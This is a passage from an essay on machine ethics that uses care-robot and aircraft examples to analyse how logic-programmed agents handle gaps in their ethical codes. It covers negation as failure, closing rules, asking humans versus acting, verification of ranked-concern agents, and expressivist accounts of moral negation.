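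Suspension works well for robot 1 because the life support stays on while the overseers deliberate. But if robot 2 stops to ask whether it may give the expensive medicine, the patient lies in pain until the overseers answer. Stopping has the same effect as delaying the medicine, which is one of the two wrongs the example is meant to prevent.

Ruth's case is similar. The robot can't prove that injecting her is permissible, so it stops. It can't prove that waiting is permissible either, yet stopping means waiting. Written as a logic program, the policy is

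```
do(A) ← action(A), permitted(A).
do(wait) ← not do(inject).
```

The second line determines what the robot does when it can derive no verdict, without classifying the injection as forbidden. The robot can therefore truthfully tell the nurse that its rules have a gap, but Ruth still doesn't get adrenaline. Under "Do nothing unless permitted", the robot must prove that an action is permitted before taking it, unless that action is waiting.

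A code can include a norm against harmful waiting. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which Bringsjord and colleagues use as a sample code, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They formalise it as an obligation to see to it that no injurious state of affairs comes about. With that norm, the program would have a reason not to wait. It might also have a reason not to inject, because Ines may need her injector later.

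### The price of an answer

Asking is worthwhile if the chance of avoiding a mistake outweighs the harm done by the delay. Let q be the probability that the nurse would correct the robot, H the harm her correction prevents, c the harm per minute of waiting, and t the number of minutes. If the nurse is always right, asking pays when

qH > ct

Suppose, for illustration, that each minute of delay lowers Ruth's chance of survival by three percentage points and that the nurse would stop the robot in one case in ten. A two-minute phone call lowers her chance by six points, so it is worthwhile only if the mistake it prevents is worse than a 60-point drop in someone's chance of survival. Using Ines's injector is unlikely to be that bad. A fifteen-minute wait lowers Ruth's chance by 45 points, so it is worthwhile only if the mistake is worse than 450 points, or four and a half deaths.

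For the hidden pill, asking has almost no downside (c is close to zero), so the robot should ask. The calculation depends on numbers the robot may not have, and a robot that underestimates q will ask too rarely. But a policy of always asking also relies on an estimate, namely that delay never does much harm.

If nobody answers, the program needs a further rule. Its designers could choose either of these:

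```
do(inject) ← deadline_passed, not refused(inject).
do(wait) ← deadline_passed, not approved(inject).
```

Designers may have an agent refer a case to a human when it can derive no verdict, so that they don't need a default rule permitting or forbidding the action. They still need one for when the human doesn't answer by the deadline, because the agent must then either act, which treats the lack of an answer as approval, or refrain, which treats it as refusal.

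Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge two relevant difficulties. The first is that humans who work with robots sometimes fail in their own duties, and the basic framework makes no provision for situations that are already morally bad, such as when a nurse has left her post. The second is speed. They estimate that the formulas describing a code and its setting would number no more than about four million, which they think provers can handle quickly enough, but a faster prover would not shorten the wait for the nurse. They also recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations for which nobody can state the governing principles in clear English. That advice is sensible, but the care home had principles it could state in English and still had never discussed the injector.

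Some of the delay is avoidable. The robot could call the nurse and, if permitted, fetch the injector while the phone rings. The home could also decide in advance, with a standing instruction for any resident who may die before help comes. The nurse's eventual answer could become a training case for a system like GenEth, but that would help only future residents.

### Ranking the plans that remain

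An agent can also be built to choose the least bad option without waiting for permission. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes such an agent for an unmanned aircraft. It is a BDI agent, so its program represents beliefs, desires and intentions and selects from a library of plans written by a programmer. The designers assume that these plans, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical. If no plan applies, or one has been tried without success, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate.

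Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for graver concerns. The agent compares the gravest concern each plan would violate and prefers the plan where that concern ranks lower. If they tie, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the plans are still tied, it compares them at the next rank down.

In the main example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right.

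| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Carry straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. All three plans violate something, so an agent that required a plan with no violations would reject them all. Because the brakes have failed, it would then roll straight on, which is the worst of the three. In this case, doing nothing is itself one of the plans listed in the table.

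The method works for Ruth if the planner labels `inject` with a minor concern about other people's medicine and `wait` with a grave one about letting a resident die. The robot then injects her at once. But if the planner records only harms that the robot would actively cause, `wait` gets no label and the robot waits. The aircraft's planner counts what happens if the agent carries on as before, and a care robot's planner would have to do the same.

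Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, and ignore how badly. If a ditch on the left of the runway makes turning left impossible, the agent turns right, towards the member of staff, because people have rank 3 and a manned aircraft has rank 4. It does so even if the other aircraft is almost certain to clear the runway in time. The ranking also gives one person on the ground the same weight as twenty.

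A ranking can also have gaps. The prototype assumes that the aircraft is always in exactly one context, such as taxiing or landing, and that each context has one ranked list. Dennis and colleagues point out that contexts could overlap. If one list ranks concern A and another ranks concern B, but nothing ranks A against B, the agent can't tell which plan is more ethical and would need one of the other policies.

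### What the verification established

The researchers checked their agent with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, using a second scenario in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps approaching. The planner then offers three plans: turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule; return to base, which risks a collision in the air; or make an emergency landing, which carries that risk and others. In the scripted run, the agent turns left, the intruder follows, and the agent returns to base.

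The check allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any point and each plan to succeed or fail, which produced 54 states. The model checker confirmed four properties, one for each concern, in 21 to 25 seconds each. Together, these properties mean that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. The paper concludes that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices".

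The later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), adds the qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs involve negation as failure in two places.

One is the rule that decides whether anything is wrong during the line-up:

```
all_well ← not brakes_complete_failure.
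```

If the brakes fail only partly, or a tyre bursts, the program still derives `all_well` and the agent continues its normal take-off plan. The agent uses the ethical ranking only after that plan has failed, and by then the aircraft may have hit something. So the circumstances are unforeseen only in a limited sense. The agent can handle an emergency without a ready-made plan, but somebody must have foreseen that kind of emergency.

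The other place is the treatment of labels. The agent treats a plan without labels as violating nothing, so it ranks that plan above every labelled one. If the planner proposed landing in a playground and omitted the label about people, the agent would choose the playground. The four properties would still hold, because each applies only when the chosen plan violates some concern. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planners' answers by hand for each scenario, so the labels were right. The verification does not test whether a real planner would supply the right labels.

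The printed code for the brake failure also reverses the ranks given in the text, putting the manned aircraft at 1 and the agent's own aircraft at 4. Under the paper's definition, the agent would then go straight on. The paper reports that it turns left, so the error is probably only in the printed version. But a model checker given the reversed ranks could still confirm that the agent follows them.

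### Checking the agent while it runs

Verification before deployment doesn't cover the rules or goals that some agents learn afterwards. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) therefore adds rules by which an agent checks its own behaviour as it operates. She doesn't prescribe an ethical theory, and designers can write the ethical conditions by hand or have the agent learn them.

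Some of these are metarules, which control whether an action goes ahead. Slightly simplified, her two examples are

```
solve(A) ← context(C), role(R), allowed(C, R, A), ethical(C, R, A).
solve_not(A) ← context(C), ethical_exception(C, A).
```

Context and role matter because an action such as shooting an enemy may be fine in a video game and wrong in the street. If a `solve` rule covers an action, the action goes ahead only if the program can derive `solve`. If a `solve_not` rule covers it, the action goes ahead only if the program can't derive `solve_not`. An action that no metarule covers goes ahead. For the injection, about which the code has no norm, the result depends on which kind of metarule the designers wrote:

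| Metarules that cover the injection | Result |
|---|---|
| none | the robot injects Ruth |
| only `solve_not` | the robot injects Ruth |
| only `solve` | the robot waits |
| both | the robot waits |

The metarules contain both the permissive and the prohibitive closing rule. A designer who writes one `solve` rule for all actions, as in Costantini's example, has chosen the prohibitive rule.

Her other tool, which suits emergencies better, pairs a constraint on what happens over time with a countermeasure for when the constraint fails. In one example, the rescue after an accident must never be late, so when traffic blocks the ambulance, the agent sends a helicopter or a boat, whichever will arrive sooner. Waiting can therefore violate a constraint and trigger an action. In another example, a robot whose battery runs low after ordinary use stops working and alerts its user to a possible fault.

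The care home could have a constraint that no severe reaction goes untreated for more than two minutes, with the nearest injector as the countermeasure. That would save Ruth, but only if someone had thought to write the constraint and the metarules permitted the countermeasure. A general `solve` rule would block the countermeasure for the same reason that it blocked the original action.

The agent may also notice a problem late, because it checks each constraint only at intervals. In Costantini's example of an office heating system, the default interval is ten minutes. If Ruth's reaction began just after a check, a robot using that interval would not notice it for almost ten minutes. A designer can shorten the interval, which takes more computing time, or tie the check to an event such as an alarm. Costantini leaves an explicit treatment of deadlines to future work.

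One of her constraints makes the agent drop any goal it has acquired unless the program can show that the designer specified it and the user approved it. She reasonably worries that learning agents may drift away from what people want. But Ruth can't speak, so if she counts as the user, the robot would drop the goal of treating her even if its designers had written it into the program.

Costantini tested the speed of her approach by having an agent add up to 500 items to a queue and remove them again without admitting a duplicate. A plain Prolog version was slightly faster with few items, but her system was faster with more. This supports her claim that run-time checks are fast enough to be practical, but the test involved no ethical decisions, so it isn't evidence that the checks catch unethical decisions.

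### When the program doesn't register a gap

All these policies start from some signal, such as a failed proof, a missing plan or a violated constraint. A code without the right predicates may give no signal. Suppose the care home's board has now considered Ruth's case and added

```
permitted(inject(P, I)) ← severe_reaction(P), injector(I).
```

A month later, Ruth and Ines both have allergic reactions to the same pudding, and the only injector in the building belongs to Ines. Ruth collapses first. The program derives a permission to use the injector on her, but the code has no predicate for who owns it or whether the owner needs it.

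Under the policy of Bringsjord and colleagues, the robot has its proof, so it doesn't ask. In the system of Dennis and colleagues, an ordinary plan is available, so the robot does no ranking. Costantini's constraint on untreated reactions would detect that Ines is ill, but only after the robot has used up her injector. Treating Ruth first may be right, but the robot would do so without comparing the two women's needs.

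The home could try to collect missing considerations in advance by interviewing residents, families and staff. Dennis and her co-author Michael Fisher doubt that eliciting values from the people affected is enough to guarantee a correct system. Interviews would probably still help here, since Ines would readily say that the injector is hers, but only if someone asked her about injectors.

Dennis and colleagues sketch a more ambitious solution for contexts that the designers don't know about. When the aircraft enters such a context, it would send its general concerns, such as "do not harm people", to another agent that represents the context. That agent would reply with the concrete outcomes that count as violations there. Both agents would have to understand the general concerns in the same way. The solution also moves the problem of missing labels to the other agent, because any outcome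 missing from its reply would again count as harmless.

### A language model as translator

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues could assume that machines were unable to work directly with natural language, so people had to formalise both the ethical code and the situation. A language model can now draft either formalisation. *Principles2Plan* uses a language model to propose rules, which a user then reviews. A model could also turn a description of an emergency into facts for an ethics program, including facts that no sensor measures.

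To make use of that, the board could replace its rule with one that takes the owner into account:

```
permitted(inject(P, I)) ← severe_reaction(P), owner(I, O), not severe_reaction(O).
```

A resident calls the robot over the intercom: Ruth can't breathe, and Ines had the same pudding and says her throat is closing. The model has to translate this into facts. A more cautious version of the rule would have `-severe_reaction(O)` as its last condition, so that the program needs positive information that the owner is well. The table gives the results for four possible translations of the sentence about Ines, assuming that the model gets everything else right:

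| Translation of the sentence about Ines | Rule with `not` | Rule with explicit negation |
|---|---|---|
| `severe_reaction(ines)` | no permission | no permission |
| nothing | permission | no permission |
| `throat_closing(ines)` | permission | no permission |
| `-severe_reaction(ines)` | permission | permission |

Under the rule with `not`, the program treats a fact that the translator omits as false, just as it would if a nurse had forgotten to enter it. The third row shows a subtler version of the same error. The model includes the correct symptom but gives it a name that appears in no rule, so the program can't use it. Explicit negation protects against both errors, but not against the one in the last translation, where the model adds a denial that isn't in the original text.

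Under the cautious rule, the program may derive no permission even when Ines is well. This happens if the caller mentions only Ruth, because an accurate translation then contains nothing about Ines. The robot has to take time to find out how she is or fall back on one of the earlier policies.

Designers could ask the model to mark every listed predicate as true, false or not stated for each person involved. That would make omissions visible and prevent the model from inventing predicate names. They could also ask it to return any part of the message that fits none of the predicates. If the code had no predicate for reactions, the sentence about Ines's throat would come back untranslated, whereas the original program could not have flagged it. The model might overlook the sentence in this step too, so designers would need to test separately how reliably it returns unmatched text.

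A test of such a translator should count omissions and inventions separately, because they can have opposite effects on the verdict. It should also measure how often the translator gets a whole situation right, because a high score per fact can hide frequent omissions. A model that captures each relevant fact with probability 0.95, independently of the others, captures all ten facts in a situation with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. It would therefore omit at least one fact in about two in five such situations, although not every omission changes the verdict.

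Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proofs to tests because a system that has succeeded in every trial can still fail in the next. Using a language model to supply the prover's premises brings that uncertainty back, even if the proof is flawless, because the designers know the model's reliability only from trials.

If the model proposes a new norm during the emergency, somebody also has to decide whether to adopt it. In seconds, the model could write a rule that gives the injector to Ruth because she collapsed first, or one that gives it to Ines because it is hers, and the program would apply whichever rule it received. Under Bringsjord and colleagues' approach, humans choose the ethical code, so the nurse would have to approve the rule first.

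## What a failed proof means on different accounts of moral language

A nurse who approves a rule for the care robot makes a moral judgment, which the program then applies. When the program fails to derive `wrong(A)`, nobody may have made any judgment about A, but the designers can still have the robot print "A is not wrong". "Not p" can be read as "p is false" or as "the program gives no grounds for p", but this distinction doesn't settle what makes a moral statement false, which philosophers disagree about.

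Take the privacy code again, with `wrong` in place of `forbidden` and two available actions, hiding the pill in the yoghurt and leaving it untouched:

```
action(hide_pill).  action(leave_pill).
wrong(X) ← discloses(X), not consented(X).
```

Neither action discloses anything, so the program can't derive that either is wrong.

### Expressivism and the missing "not"

Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing the act. On this view, in the words of a University of Amsterdam summary (2019), moral terms "do not refer to real or existing properties", unlike "red".

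This view faces the Frege–Geach problem. Someone can accept "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying. But if "lying is wrong" means something different inside that sentence than it does on its own, we can't combine the two to conclude that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. Ethics programs contain many such sentences. For example, a programmer can write `permitted(A) ← action(A), not wrong(A)` without disapproving of anything.

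Expressivists reply that they need to explain which attitude a longer sentence expresses, given the attitudes that its parts express. Negation ought to be the easiest case. Nicholas Unwin argued in 1999, and again in *Norms and Negation* (2001), that it is a hard one. As Schroeder (2008) presents the argument in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, a report of someone's moral view has three places for a "not". Suppose a nurse called Nora has a view about the pill:

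| Report about Nora | Expressivist paraphrase | Counterpart in a program |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks hiding the pill is wrong | She disapproves of hiding it | `wrong(hide_pill)` |
| She does not think hiding it is wrong | She does not disapprove of hiding it | `not wrong(hide_pill)` |
| She thinks hiding it is not wrong | ? | `-wrong(hide_pill)` |
| She thinks not hiding it is wrong | She disapproves of not hiding it | `wrong(leave_pill)` |

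"Nora thinks hiding the pill is wrong" has three places for a "not", but "Nora disapproves of hiding the pill" has only two, so expressivists have no paraphrase for "Nora thinks hiding the pill is not wrong". They can't use "Nora does not disapprove of hiding the pill" because, as *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* points out, that is also true if she has never considered the matter or is undecided.

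The right-hand column is an added comparison, since these philosophers were not discussing logic programs. It aligns negation as failure with the second report and explicit negation with the third. A closed program breaks that alignment. The permissive closing rule

```
-wrong(A) ← action(A), not wrong(A).
```

takes the program from the second row to the third. If Nora reasoned like this, she would approve of every act she had never thought about.

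The prohibitive closing rule can cause a different confusion. Suppose the ethics board expressly permits hiding the pill and has no view on leaving it alone:

```
-wrong(hide_pill).
wrong(A) ← action(A), not -wrong(A).
```

The program now derives `wrong(leave_pill)`, which moves it from the third row to the fourth. It concludes that the robot must hide the pill, although the board said that the robot may hide it.

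Another mismatch doesn't depend on closing rules. If the code contained a rule against deception and the fact that hiding the pill deceives the patient, the program would derive that hiding it is wrong. Nora might accept both statements without drawing that conclusion. Incurvati and Schlöder's *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* accounts for this sort of lapse by distinguishing the attitudes people have from those they are committed to having. Someone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion when another person points it out, or else admit to a mistake. So `not wrong(hide_pill)` is closer to "nothing Nora accepts commits her to thinking it wrong" than to a report of what she thinks.

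### Plans that settle everything

Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, explains moral judgments as a kind of planning. His central device is the hyperplan, an imaginary plan for every situation anyone could face. In each situation, a hyperplan "either forbids an alternative or permits it", and it always permits at least one. Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, explains how hyperplans can represent the views of people whose own plans are far less complete. The hyperplans a person has not ruled out represent her view, and she thinks an act is wrong if all of them forbid it.

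With two options, there are only three complete plans for the robot's situation: permit only leaving the pill, permit only hiding it, or permit either. Assuming that Nora is certain of the facts, these are some of the views she could have:

| Nora's view | Only leaving | Only hiding | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding is wrong | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| Not hiding is wrong | ruled out | open | ruled out |
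| She is indifferent between the two | ruled out | ruled out | open |
| Hiding is not wrong, but she is unsure whether leaving the pill is | ruled out | open | open |
| She is undecided about both | open | open | open |

"Nora does not think hiding is wrong" is true in every row except the first, but "Nora thinks hiding is not wrong" is true only in the middle three, where she has ruled out the plan that forbids hiding. Two more combinations are possible, making seven in all. In six of them, Nora does not think hiding is wrong. She thinks it is not wrong in only three of those six, so the inference in the permissive closing rule would be mistaken in the other three.

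The column headed "Either" is controversial. According to Schroeder, Gibbard assumes that a person with a complete plan is never neutral between doing something and not doing it. Without that column, ruling out "only leaving" leaves "only hiding", so anyone who thinks hiding is not wrong also thinks that not hiding is wrong. The third and fourth reports about Nora are then equivalent.

The repair Schroeder describes comes from *Negation for expressivists* (Dreier, 2006), which distinguishes being undecided, or not having made up one's mind what to do, from being indifferent, or having concluded that it doesn't matter. Someone with a complete plan can't be undecided but can be indifferent. Yalcin thinks Gibbard's model already allows this, because a hyperplan may permit several options. He quotes Gibbard's remark about Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay.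 Gibbard says a wiser ass would choose one bale without ruling out the other. Schroeder answers that Gibbard needs complete plans without indifference for a separate argument about which natural properties moral words pick out. Whoever is right about Gibbard, an ethics program needs the distinction, because a board that finds the reasons evenly balanced is indifferent, while one that has never discussed hidden pills is undecided.

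### A complete plan by stipulation

With the permissive closing rule, the program permits both hiding the pill and leaving it. Its output therefore matches the hyperplan in the "Either" column, and in that sense the designers have stipulated a complete plan. They have also treated indecision as indifference, although nobody concluded that it makes no difference whether the robot hides the pill.

If the code grants no permissions, the prohibitive closing rule forbids both actions. That isn't a complete plan, because a hyperplan has to leave the agent something to do. Even under the permissive rule, the resemblance to a hyperplan extends only to actions that somebody has listed. A hyperplan covers every option open to anyone, including options missing from the robot's program, such as asking the patient whether she would like the tablet crushed.

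Gibbard's use of complete plans is more cautious than a closing rule. Morton sets out the principle behind it in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*. A person's present state of mind can be consistently extended in different ways until it contains a belief about every fact and a plan for every contingency. She is committed to whatever she would accept in all of these extensions. If Nora is undecided, she could go on to forbid hiding the pill or to permit it, so she isn't committed to either answer. A closed program outputs the contents of one extension as if they followed from the code.

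Answer set programming can implement the more cautious policy. The program with one answer set for each verdict on the pill required a report to the nurse in both sets, so the robot has a duty to report however the question about hiding is settled. A designer who accepted only the conclusions common to all the answer sets would be applying something like Gibbard's principle, although the answer sets cover only completions that the program's vocabulary can express.

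Someone who has adopted a complete plan that permits hiding the pill also has to change her mind to give up that permission, whereas a closed program loses its weak permission as soon as a new prohibition covers the act.

We also can't tell from a robot's behaviour which sort of verdict it has. Yalcin describes deciding to start walking to a couch with his left foot, although he did not think that he ought to start with the left. He argues that a decision can therefore be more specific than the judgment behind it. The robot that waited beside Ruth is a more extreme example. It waited because it could not derive a permission to inject her, and it had made no judgment about either option.

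### Schroeder's diagnosis and a reply

Expressivists could fill the gap in the first table by taking "hiding the pill is not wrong" to express another attitude, tolerance. This attitude must be more than the absence of disapproval. Mabrito (2018), in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*, makes the same point about a proposal by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, which requires being "unopposed" to an act to differ from simply not being opposed to it.

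Schroeder objects that this does not explain why disapproving of an act is inconsistent with tolerating it, as it must be if "hiding is wrong" and "hiding is not wrong" contradict each other. He distinguishes A-type inconsistency, which involves one attitude towards two incompatible contents, such as believing that grass is green and believing that it isn't, from B-type inconsistency, which involves two attitudes towards one content. Disapproval and tolerance of hiding the pill would be B-type, and he thinks expressivists may not simply assume that such pairs are inconsistent. He argues in *Being For* (2008) that because expressivists had not yet explained the contradiction, it was unclear whether expressivism could be true at all.

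Tolerance can't be disapproval of something else either. Suppose "hiding is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some act x, incompatible with hiding, and "not hiding is not wrong" expressed disapproval of some act y, incompatible with not hiding. Doing x would then involve not hiding the pill, and doing y would involve hiding it, so x and y would be incompatible. If disapproving of incompatible things is inconsistent, nobody could consistently accept both sentences. But anyone who is indifferent about hiding the pill accepts both.

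Schroeder illustrates the objection with a speaker who treats "permissible" and "impermissible" as names for two unrelated properties and declares that nothing can have both. Ethics programmers do this all the time. If `permitted` and `wrong` are separate predicates, only an extra line stops the program from deriving both:

```
← permitted(A), wrong(A).
```

Gelfond and Lifschitz's explicit negation works in much the same way, since a solver can treat `-wrong(A)` as a new atom and reject any set that also contains `wrong(A)`. This is enough for a programmer, who only needs to catch contradictions, but an expressivist also has to explain why `wrong(A)` and `-wrong(A)` contradict each other.

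Schroeder's diagnosis is that "disapproves" has too little internal structure. We don't treat "believes-green" as a single, unanalysable attitude. It consists of belief and the property of being green, and a "not" fits between them. He therefore analyses disapproval as a general positive attitude, *being for*, directed at blaming people for an act. The four reports then become:

- Nora is for blaming people for hiding the pill.
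- Nora is not for blaming people for hiding it.
- Nora is for not blaming people for hiding it.
- Nora is for blaming people for not hiding it.

The first and third now clash in the same way as two contradictory beliefs. Under this analysis, a program's closing rule is to be for not blaming people whenever it can't show that it is for blaming them, which makes the rule look much less innocent.

Schroeder says that his solution works for a purely moral language, but that he has not shown it to work when moral and descriptive words are mixed. He does not claim to have vindicated expressivism. The privacy rule mixes the two kinds of words, with disclosure and consent in its conditions and wrongness in its conclusion, so this limitation matters here.

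Incurvati and Schlöder defend expressivists against Schroeder. They argue that every theory, including his, must take some inconsistency as basic. Schroeder relies on the fact that beliefs with inconsistent contents are themselves inconsistent. This does not hold for every attitude, since one can wonder both whether p and whether not-p. Incurvati and Schlöder start from the clash between assent and dissent, which is observable in how people answer "yes" and "no". Other B-type clashes are familiar, such as believing something while wondering whether it is true. Baker and Woods (2015), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, also use everyday examples to defend B-type inconsistency. I find this reply persuasive against the charge that only expressivists leave something unexplained.

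On Incurvati and Schlöder's account, "wrong" is an ordinary predicate that "not" can modify, and its meaning comes from two inferences. A speaker who assents to "hiding the pill is wrong" is committed to disapproving of hiding the pill, and a speaker who disapproves of hiding it is committed to assenting to that sentence.

They also distinguish rejecting a statement from asserting its negation. For example, Alice says that X or Y will win an election. Bob rejects this because Z could win too, but he isn't asserting that X and Y will both lose. If Z drops out, Bob can accept Alice's claim without having changed his mind. If he had asserted that X and Y would both lose, he would have to take that back.

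Bob's rejection resembles negation as failure because new information can undo it. The assertion resembles explicit negation, where new information supporting the opposite creates a conflict. But a failed proof is weaker than even Bob's "no", because Bob has considered Alice's claim and has a reason to resist it. In Incurvati and Schlöder's logic, showing that assent would lead to a contradiction is one way to become committed to dissent. Adding `wrong(hide_pill)` to the original privacy code contradicts nothing in it, so the failed proof gives no such ground for dissent.

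### Evidence about moral facts

A moral realist thinks there are facts about right and wrong that a code can capture or miss. In Gibbard's terms, she thinks one complete plan is correct. Yalcin stresses that for Gibbard himself there is an actual world but no "actual hyperplan". For a realist, a program's failure to prove an act wrong is evidence that the act isn't wrong, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the program was to find a proof if the act was wrong.

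Let w be the probability, before anyone runs the program, that an act is wrong. Let d be the probability that the program derives its wrongness if it is wrong, and f the probability that it does so by mistake if it is not. After the proof fails, the probability that the act is wrong is

w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f))

This is lower than w only if d is greater than f. Suppose that w is 0.5 and that the program never classifies a permissible act as wrong. If it detects 95% of wrongs of the relevant kind, a failed proof lowers the probability of wrongness to about 5%. If it detects half of them, the probability is still one in three. The closed-world assumption is the limiting case in which d is 1 and the probability falls to zero.

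The privacy code might have a high d for disclosures of private information, but its d for hiding pills is zero, because its only rule concerns disclosures and the program could not have derived any other kind of wrong. So although the search was thorough, it does not change the probability.

Designers could estimate d by running the program on acts that people already agree are wrong and that were not used to write it. The test would probably overestimate d in unfamiliar situations, since people can include only the wrongs they have thought of. Even a 5% chance of doing something seriously wrong can be a good reason to ask a nurse first.

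### Reports about a code

On a code-relative reading, "not wrong" means only that the act's wrongness does not follow from the code. Ordinary speakers also report norms in this detached way. In an example from Silk, who studies words such as "ought" and "must", a lapsed Catholic says that she has to go to confession but isn't going to. She is reporting what her church's norms require without endorsing them. According to Silk, "must" usually conveys that the speaker accepts the norms, while "be required to" usually doesn't.

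Negation as failure suits this reading perfectly, because a complete search for a rule is the right way to find out that there isn't one. The cost is that the result guides nobody by itself. The lapsed Catholic can say what her church requires and stay at home. To get from the code to an action, the robot needs a further instruction, such as

```
do(A) ← preferred(A), not wrong(A).
```

A designer who adds this line endorses the code, including whatever it leaves out. She can't defend the robot's behaviour by saying that `not wrong` was only a report about the code, because her line made the robot act on that result.

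### One log entry

Suppose the designers have added the permissive closing rule, and the patient's daughter finds this entry in the robot's log:

```
-wrong(hide_pill)
```

| Reading | Meaning of the entry | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Hiding the pill is in fact not wrong | Good evidence, such as a failed search through a code that would probably have captured the wrong |
| Expressivist | Tolerance of hiding the pill | Somebody with authority over the code has made up their mind to tolerate it |
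| Code-relative | Nothing in this code makes hiding the pill wrong | A complete search |

On the expressivist reading, it is unclear whose tolerance the entry expresses. A robot that runs four lines of code presumably doesn't tolerate anything, so the best candidates are the ethics board's members. But they have never discussed hidden pills, so the entry attributes to them an attitude they don't have. On the realist reading, the entry could be true, but the failed proof gives no reason to believe it. Only the code-relative reading makes the entry correct, but then the entry doesn't answer the daughter's question if she is asking whether the robot should have deceived her mother.

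Now suppose that the board discusses it and writes the same line into the code as an explicit permission. The log looks the same. For an expressivist, the entry now expresses an attitude the board really has, so the earlier objection disappears. A realist will want to know how good the board's judgment is, because a considered permission can still be a mistake. On the code-relative reading, the entry was correct before and still is, and the daughter would have to look up its derivation to find out that anyone had thought about her mother.
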